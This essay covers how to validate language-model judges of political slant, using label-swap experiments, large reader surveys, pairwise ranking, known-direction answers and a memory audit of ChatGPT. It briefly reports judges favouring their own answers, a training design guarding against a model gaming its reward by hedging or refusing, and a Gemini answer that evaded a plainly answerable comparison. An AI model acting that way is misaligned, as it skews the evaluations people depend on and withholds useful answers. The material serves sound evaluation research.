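Researchers can test for some shared errors by changing only the party label on a statement. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) used 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Ten people had already rated these statements as positive, neutral or negative towards immigration, with party labels assigned at random. Four models then rated each statement with no label and with each of four party labels.

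The Green Party's name made both people and models more likely to call a statement positive, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made them more likely to call it negative. In the analysis closest to the human study, the Green Party's name raised the chance of a positive rating by 46 percentage points for the models and 22 for people. A more cautious analysis put the models' increase at 14 points. The models also reacted to the names of the two centrist parties, which had no clear effect on people.

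People and models moved in the same direction, so a validation study that left the party names visible would count some of this shared reaction as evidence that the scorer works. Whether the reaction is an error depends on what the score is for. If the score describes the text alone, the party name shouldn't affect it. But voters normally know who is speaking, and a promise of a "modern and objective immigration policy" may mean different things coming from the Greens and from the Freedom Party.

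The Austrian experiment used models that are now old, but *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, November 2026) found that names still matter. In this study, an OpenAI model played voters with different values and reacted to 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders. The model saw each post without a name and under each leader's name. On a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support), naming the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10. Naming Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox lowered it by 0.19.

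This evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated voters' reactions rather than slant scores. Yeste and colleagues also cite research closer to slant scoring, in which Park and Kim found that naming a news outlet shifts models' bias ratings of the same article towards the outlet's known leaning.

The Spanish study also suggests that a model's knowledge of politics can go out of date. The simulated voters ranked the leaders in the same order as real voters in every monthly survey up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cut-off. From 2025 the match weakened among voters on the right. Several judges with similar cut-off dates could share an outdated idea of where the parties stand.

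Names don't always affect scores much. When *Poli-Bias* hid the names of countries from its two judges, the scores changed only slightly. Names are harder to hide when the answer is about the parties themselves, but testers can swap "Democrats" and "Republicans" in a pair of answers and check whether the judge's verdict switches sides too.

### Judges that grade their own answers

A judge that favours its own answers could make its developer's chatbot look better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. The judges seem to favour the kind of text they produce, whether or not the names are shown.

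*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports one analysis in which telling a judge whether a text was its own shifted the score by 0.47 points on average, while the true source had no clear effect. The researchers had matched the texts for quality, which may have removed some of the features that lead judges to score their own work higher. Labels don't always favour the judge. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored one text 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival model.

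Evidence from political texts is mixed on whether models favor their own output. In *Clash of Languages*, Command-A rated its own pairs even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did, while the differences for Gemini and GPT were less than half a point. Grok rated its own encyclopedia as more biased than Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin than any other judge (0.04 points, compared with 0.24 for Claude).

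*Poli-Bias* avoided having a judge score its own answers by using a Claude judge and testing no Claude chatbots. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour other models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Comparing a judge with outside judges also can't reveal a preference that they all share. For example, if every judge favours long, carefully hedged answers, the comparison won't show that any of them is biased.

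### Forty-seven news outlets

Agreement with experts can also be misleading if the scorer has seen their ratings. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three models to rate the bias and credibility of 27 American and 20 German news outlets. They compared the models' ratings with those from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which they treated as expert opinion, and with surveys of the public. The table gives the rank correlations for the American outlets.

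| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, bias | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Experts, bias | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Models, credibility | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.05 to 0.14 | −0.24 to −0.01 |
| Experts, credibility | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models agreed most closely with the experts, but they rated outlets by name without reading any articles, so they may have been recalling published ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, Llama did so in 0.04%, and Mixtral never did. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that two of the three models had seen the expert ratings in training. A model can use a rating without naming its source, so these percentages don't show how much the models copied.

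The parties differed much less on bias than on credibility. With only 27 outlets, the models' slightly better match with Democrats on bias could be due to chance. On credibility, the models and the experts were both much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent left-wing bias may come from their closeness to expert opinion. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the experts or the Republicans were right about any outlet. In Germany, the models' bias ratings correlated at 0.89 or more with those of every political group, so all the groups put the outlets in much the same order.

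### The model as one rater

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) proposes treating a language model like a single expert in an expert survey, as a fallible judge whose scores researchers should study and pool with those of other judges. He had nine models place 80 political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 scales, each from −10 to +10. The models' alpha was 0.86.

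Gara publishes a range when the raters' scores are far apart. For example, on support for the existing regime, five models scored the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham at −9 or −10, and four scored it at +7 or +8. All nine had the correct information that the group had overthrown one government and now led another, but they differed on which government to treat as the regime. An average of about −2 would not have matched either interpretation.

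Gara worries most that the models all learned the same picture of the region from English-language media, which no statistic calculated from their scores alone could detect. He found little difference between models built in the United States and models built in China, but he notes that all nine could still share that picture.

One model rescored 117 of the placements after reading party platforms and other sources, and its scores changed by an average of 3.7 points. Different models scoring from memory typically differed by only about two points, so they agreed closely partly because they remembered similar things. Gara has not yet collected the independent human scores that he says the method needs.

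A model that judges chatbot answers is given the text, so it relies less on memory. It still needs memory to notice an omission, because the missing argument isn't in the text. If the judge and the chatbot learned from similar sources, the judge may lack the argument that the chatbot left out.

When scores from models and people are pooled, the result also depends on how much weight the models get. Suppose that three people and nine models rate an answer, and the models share an offset of two points to the left. Averaging all 12 scores equally shifts the result by 1.5 points. Counting the models' average as one rater alongside the three people reduces the shift to 0.5 points.

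### What a balanced panel can correct

Defenders of these scorers can reasonably argue that a politically balanced panel will correct a judge's lean, which would address many of the problems above. Conservatives are likely to notice slights against conservatives that a left-leaning judge misses, and liberals are likely to do the same with a right-leaning judge. If all the experts in the outlet study had shared Democrats' views of credibility, adding Republicans would have exposed the difference at once. Kohli's results also suggest that people's errors are less alike than models'.

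Calibrating an automated judge to a human panel corrects only the errors that the panel doesn't share. Suppose a judge scores answers about firearms five points too far right, three because it treats insults to Republican politicians as plain description and two because it treats "gun safety laws" as a neutral phrase. The panel recognizes that the insults are slanted but also treats the phrase as neutral. After calibration, the judge's scores are still two points too far right, but the average difference between judge and panel is zero, as it would be if the judge had no error left.

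Balancing a panel by party makes a shared political blind spot less likely, but it does less to prevent blind spots that come from similar education or training.

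## Evidence that does not depend on a small panel

A large survey is one way to test slant scores without known correct scores, because thousands of readers with no shared training are less likely than three panellists to have the same blind spot. Researchers can also test a scorer on cases where they know what to expect from a valid score, such as an answer rewritten to favour one side. Cronbach and Meehl's approach to validity relies on many such tests.

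### Ten thousand readers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the survey behind the death-penalty example. They asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political topics, removed the models' names from the answers and showed them in pairs to 10,007 Americans. The survey collected 180,126 judgements, or about 250 for each combination of model and topic, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

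Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents chose which of two answers was more biased, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where negative scores mean a slant towards the Democrats. Respondents saw it as left-leaning on 27 topics and unslanted on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and respondents saw it as left-leaning on six topics, right-leaning on three and unslanted on 21.

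Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the strength of the slant than about its direction. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, and they saw one in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in those of seven. Hall describes a later run in *AI’s Political Architecture*, using models released by late summer 2025. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did, but Democrats still saw it in three of five major models. Grok ranked as the most left-leaning, up from second in the first run.

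The Democrats' judgements are the most informative, because the hostile media effect would tend to make Democrats see the answers as further right than they were. Their reports of a left slant are therefore hard to explain as partisan complaint. The effect could explain some of the extra slant that Republicans saw, so the exact average still depends on how many people from each party took part.

The researchers also told the models to be neutral. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. Readers were also more likely to trust these answers. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as much better than answers that leaned either way.

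A survey of this size measures perceived slant directly, so researchers can use its results to test automated scorers. The model judges of 2025 did badly on that test. Hall writes that their grades "frequently diverge from how real Americans perceive the same content". Newer judges may do better, and the survey data are available to test them. But Hall told Harrison that companies can't afford to run such large surveys regularly, which is why they want automated scorers.

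### Slant or unwelcome facts?

Readers may call an answer slanted because it reports a fact they dislike. If an answer correctly says that American buyers paid most of the cost of the 2018 tariffs, a supporter of tariffs may read it as an argument for the other side. Agreement between the parties doesn't rule this out, because opponents of tariffs may also call the answer slanted when they recognise the fact as one their own side often cites.

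This objection is weaker for questions about values. Hall told Harrison that people can agree on the basic facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most. Facts alone can't settle whether to abolish it, so an answer that simply recommends abolition favors one side. But the survey also covered tariffs and gun control, where the parties dispute facts as well as values. Hall and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

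The neutrality instruction may have affected readers by producing a fairer choice of arguments or only a more cautious tone. To separate these explanations, researchers could show readers the same arguments in confident and in cautious prose.

On some questions, caution makes an answer worse. In Hall's example, from February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, and Gemini left the answer up to each individual. Respondents to a survey of perceived slant could rate that answer as neutral, so the survey needs a separate measure of accuracy, like the one in Forum AI's audit.

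### Comparing answers in pairs

If readers only say which of two answers is further right, researchers can still place many answers on one scale. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a position θ and assumes that

*p*(readers put *i* to the right of *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

Suppose 60% of readers say answer B is further right than answer A, and 75% say answer C is further right than B. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the first comparison and 75 to 25, or 3, for the second. If A is at 0, B is at ln 1.5, or 0.41, and C is at 0.41 + ln 3, or 1.50. The model predicts odds of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 that a reader will put C to the right of A, a probability of 82%.

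Checking that prediction tests whether the three answers fit on a single line. If only 55% of readers put C to the right of A, they don't, perhaps because readers paid attention to different features in different pairs. With many answers, some results always conflict, and software finds the positions that make the observed judgements most likely.

Adding the same number to every θ leaves every probability unchanged, so the model has no zero point of its own. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall addressed this by asking readers for the direction of any bias and letting them say that neither answer was biased. The distances between θ values also depend on how consistently readers judge. If careful readers split 90 to 10 over two answers and hurried readers split 60 to 40, the model will place the answers further apart when it is fitted to the careful readers' judgments.

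Robinson and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to test positions that 22 language models had given to arguments from *Question Time*. Each model had placed each argument on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). For 934 pairs of arguments, three people then said which was further left and three others said which was further right. The two questions should produce the same ranking in reverse, and they nearly did, with an alpha of 0.889. The models' pooled scores agreed with the combined human ranking at 0.81, and single models at between 0.52 and 0.80. (The 0.86 in the paper's abstract appears to come from the pairs on which both people and models were confident.)

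This is good evidence that the models' scores put arguments in roughly the right order. Robinson and colleagues also conclude that people are better at comparing arguments than at judging them one at a time, but their figures only weakly support this, because the low alpha for single judgements (0.305) came from asking whether an argument was political at all, not how far left or right it was.

The alpha of 0.305 measures agreement between individuals, while the alpha of 0.889 measures agreement between two rankings that each combine about 2,800 judgements. All three people gave the same response on only 28% of pairs when asked which argument was further left, and on 23% when asked which was further right. About a third of the pairs were deliberately hard, matching arguments that the models had placed close together. A fair comparison of the two methods would have people rate the same 100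 arguments for slant both ways and pool the same number of judgements for each.

### Answers with a known direction

In another test, a developer asks a model for a left-leaning, a balanced and a right-leaning answer to the same question, then checks whether the scorer puts them in that order. The test doesn't need a panel because the developer's instructions set the expected order.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, ran a similar study with human readers instead of a scorer. They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts and had GPT 5.4 answer each in four ways: from the conservative side, from the liberal side, with a short paragraph for each side, and with no special instructions. They also collected ordinary answers from four other models. Each of 7,434 Americans read four answers, without knowing which model had written them or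 under what instructions, and said how much they approved of each.

The table gives average approval of GPT's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. "Conservative" and "liberal" readers are those who took that side on the issue in question, whatever their party.

| GPT 5.4's answer | Conservative readers | Liberal readers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
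| No special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 |

The gap in approval orders the three deliberate versions correctly and is almost exactly zero for the balanced one. If the gap grows in proportion to slant, GPT's ordinary answers are roughly two fifths of the way from the balanced version to the liberal one.

Grok's ordinary answers also had a gap of −0.01, but both sides approved of them less (0.60 and 0.61) than of the balanced ones, and the answers' lean changed with the issue. Liberals preferred Grok's answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A test therefore needs to report results by issue.

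Stray and colleagues also asked readers whether each answer was fair. On average, readers rated a balanced answer at most 2% less fair than an answer that argued only for their own side. People who agree with a one-sided answer are therefore poor at noticing that it is one-sided, and recruiting more of them does not solve this. A study can detect the slant only by comparing the two sides' ratings.

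Approval also depends on more than slant. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to readers who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant responded to a balanced answer on school vouchers by writing that voucher supporters "are wrong". A low rating given for that reason is weak evidence of whether the answer favoured one side.

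### Using two texts to fix a scale

Texts of known direction can also define a scorer's scale. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, used such texts to train Qwen3-14B, a small Chinese model, to write more balanced answers. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer as anchors, then scored Qwen's answers against them from 1 (left) to 5 (right). Qwen earned the most reward for a score of 3, the midpoint, provided the answer was also helpful, because otherwise it could have learned to hedge or refuse.

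Anchors make a scale easier to inspect, since anyone can read the two texts and object to them. But the midpoint is neutral only if the anchors are equally far from the centre. If the left anchor is at −20 on the Ad Fontes scale and the right one is at +10, the midpoint is at −5, and training will push every answer on that topic towards −5. Gemini both wrote the anchors and judged distances from them, so its scores were unlikely to reveal whether the typical conservative answer it wrote was too mild.

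Readers from both sides could first check the anchors. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, conservatives rated the liberal answers 0.47 and liberals rated the conservative answers 0.48. By that measure, GPT's liberal and conservative versions would be well-matched anchors on average across the 20 issues.

For their final test, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare answers to matched prompts about opposing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, much as Anthropic does with its paired requests. This test didn't use the anchors. Qwen's score for treating the two sides in similar language rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, above that of every leading model they tested. This improvement, on a different task with a different judge, is much better evidence than a higher score from Gemini would have been. However, both judges used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so both would probably miss an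 imbalance that the list leaves out.

### Obvious cases and subtle ones

A scorer can pass a test on deliberately slanted texts and still score ordinary answers poorly, just as one that does well on partisan television may do badly on chatbots. With a typical error of 5 points, it will almost always place a text at −20 to the left of one at +20, but it will put two answers that are two points apart in the right order only 61% of the time. It may also have learned to recognise slogans but not slant that comes from omissions.

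Some models struggle to classify even extreme texts, and do worse on one side than the other. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" news content but only 2.0% of "far right". The models also often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A known-direction test therefore needs slanted texts from both sides.

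A harder test is to change the answers in small steps. Researchers could start with an answer that gives four arguments for each side and remove the conservative ones one at a time. The score should move left at each step. Removing the liberal arguments instead should move it right by a similar amount. Some arguments matter more than others, so this comparison should use averages over many topics. The smallest change the scorer reliably detects would show how subtle a slant it can measure.

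If the score is meant to reflect perceived slant, people also need to rate some of the edited texts. In the first experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), an AI model softened the loaded language in left-leaning news articles. Language models simulating readers responded strongly to the changes, but real conservative readers' judgements did not change. The researchers suggest that softer words may not help if an article's underlying argument stays the same. A scorer that responds like the simulated readers would pass the step-by-step test but exaggerate how much the edits matter to people.

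### The same question with memory on and off

Many studies test whether something changes a chatbot's slant, which is easier to determine than whether the chatbot is neutral. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changed its slant just before the 2026 midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

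Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Each judge received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

ChatGPT's answers vary each time, so the researchers also had to separate that variation from the effect of memory. They took the average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the average gap between two answers with the same memory setting. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points.

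These effects are small. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points, the same as one answer in 12 moving by one point. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The analysis is preliminary, and the 160 people who agreed to install a browser extension may not be typical users.

The design does remove a constant offset, as subtracting two readings from the same bathroom scale does. If *M* is the score, *T* the true slant and *c* the offset, then, leaving random error aside,

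*M*(on) − *M*(off) = [*T*(on) + *c*] − [*T*(off) + *c*] = *T*(on) − *T*(off)

The judges can therefore measure the effect of memory without the right zero point. The same applies to the neutrality instruction in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. For the same reason, the shift can't show whether ChatGPT leans left or right overall.

Other errors remain after the subtraction. If a judge compresses its scores by half, the measured shift will be half the true shift. Reporting the shift in standard deviations largely corrects for this, because compression shrinks the standard deviation too. But random errors make the standard deviation larger, so the shift will look smaller than it is.

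A judge may also be more sensitive to one side, like the models that recognised far-left content better than far-right content. Suppose memory moves ChatGPT's answers to Democrats 0.2 points to the left and its answers to Republicans 0.2 points to the right, but the judge's scores reflect only half of any move to the right. The measured shifts will be 0.2 and 0.1, and ChatGPT will seem to accommodate Democrats more than Republicans.

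The most serious problem for this audit would be a scoring error that memory triggers. With memory on, ChatGPT may bring up subjects the user cares about, such as union jobs for one person and border security for another. If the judges score any mention of unions as left-leaning and any mention of the border as right-leaning, the answers will appear to move towards each user's party even if they treat the candidates as fairly as without memory. Both judges could make this mistake, since models from different companies often share errors. Human raters from both parties could test for it by scoring a random sample of the answers.

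### Changes that should make no difference

Scores should stay the same when an editor changes an answer without changing its slant, for example by making the same points in twice as many words with the same emphasis on each. This matters for the Princeton audit because answers with memory on also differed in structure. A judge that reacted to length or layout could have exaggerated the 0.12 gap. Such a judge would be less likely to produce the shift towards the user's own party, unless the structure changed differently for Democrats and Republicans.

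A test of whether factual errors change the slant score has to use errors that favour neither side. If an answer about the death penalty gives the wrong year for a Supreme Court ruling, it is less accurate but usually no more slanted, so its score should stay the same. But if it doubles the number of innocent people on death row, the error helps the case for abolition, and the score should move left.

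Texts with no political content offer a partial check of a scorer's zero point. If a scorer gives a hundred recipes an average of −3, it has an offset, at least on recipes. Its offset on answers about immigration may be different, so a scorer that averages zero on recipes may still be off on those answers.

Researchers also need enough texts to show that a change makes no difference. Suppose that doubling an answer's length changes its score by an amount that varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 3 points. With ten texts, the margin of error on the average change is about two points, so the true effect could be large enough to matter even if the measured average is zero. With 100 texts, the margin is about 0.6 points. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect they can tolerate, then check that the average change, plus or minus its margin of error, falls entirely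 within that limit.

A scorer that gives every text a zero would pass all these tests. They are useful only alongside other tests, preferably run on the same answers, in which the score should change, such as when a missing argument is added.
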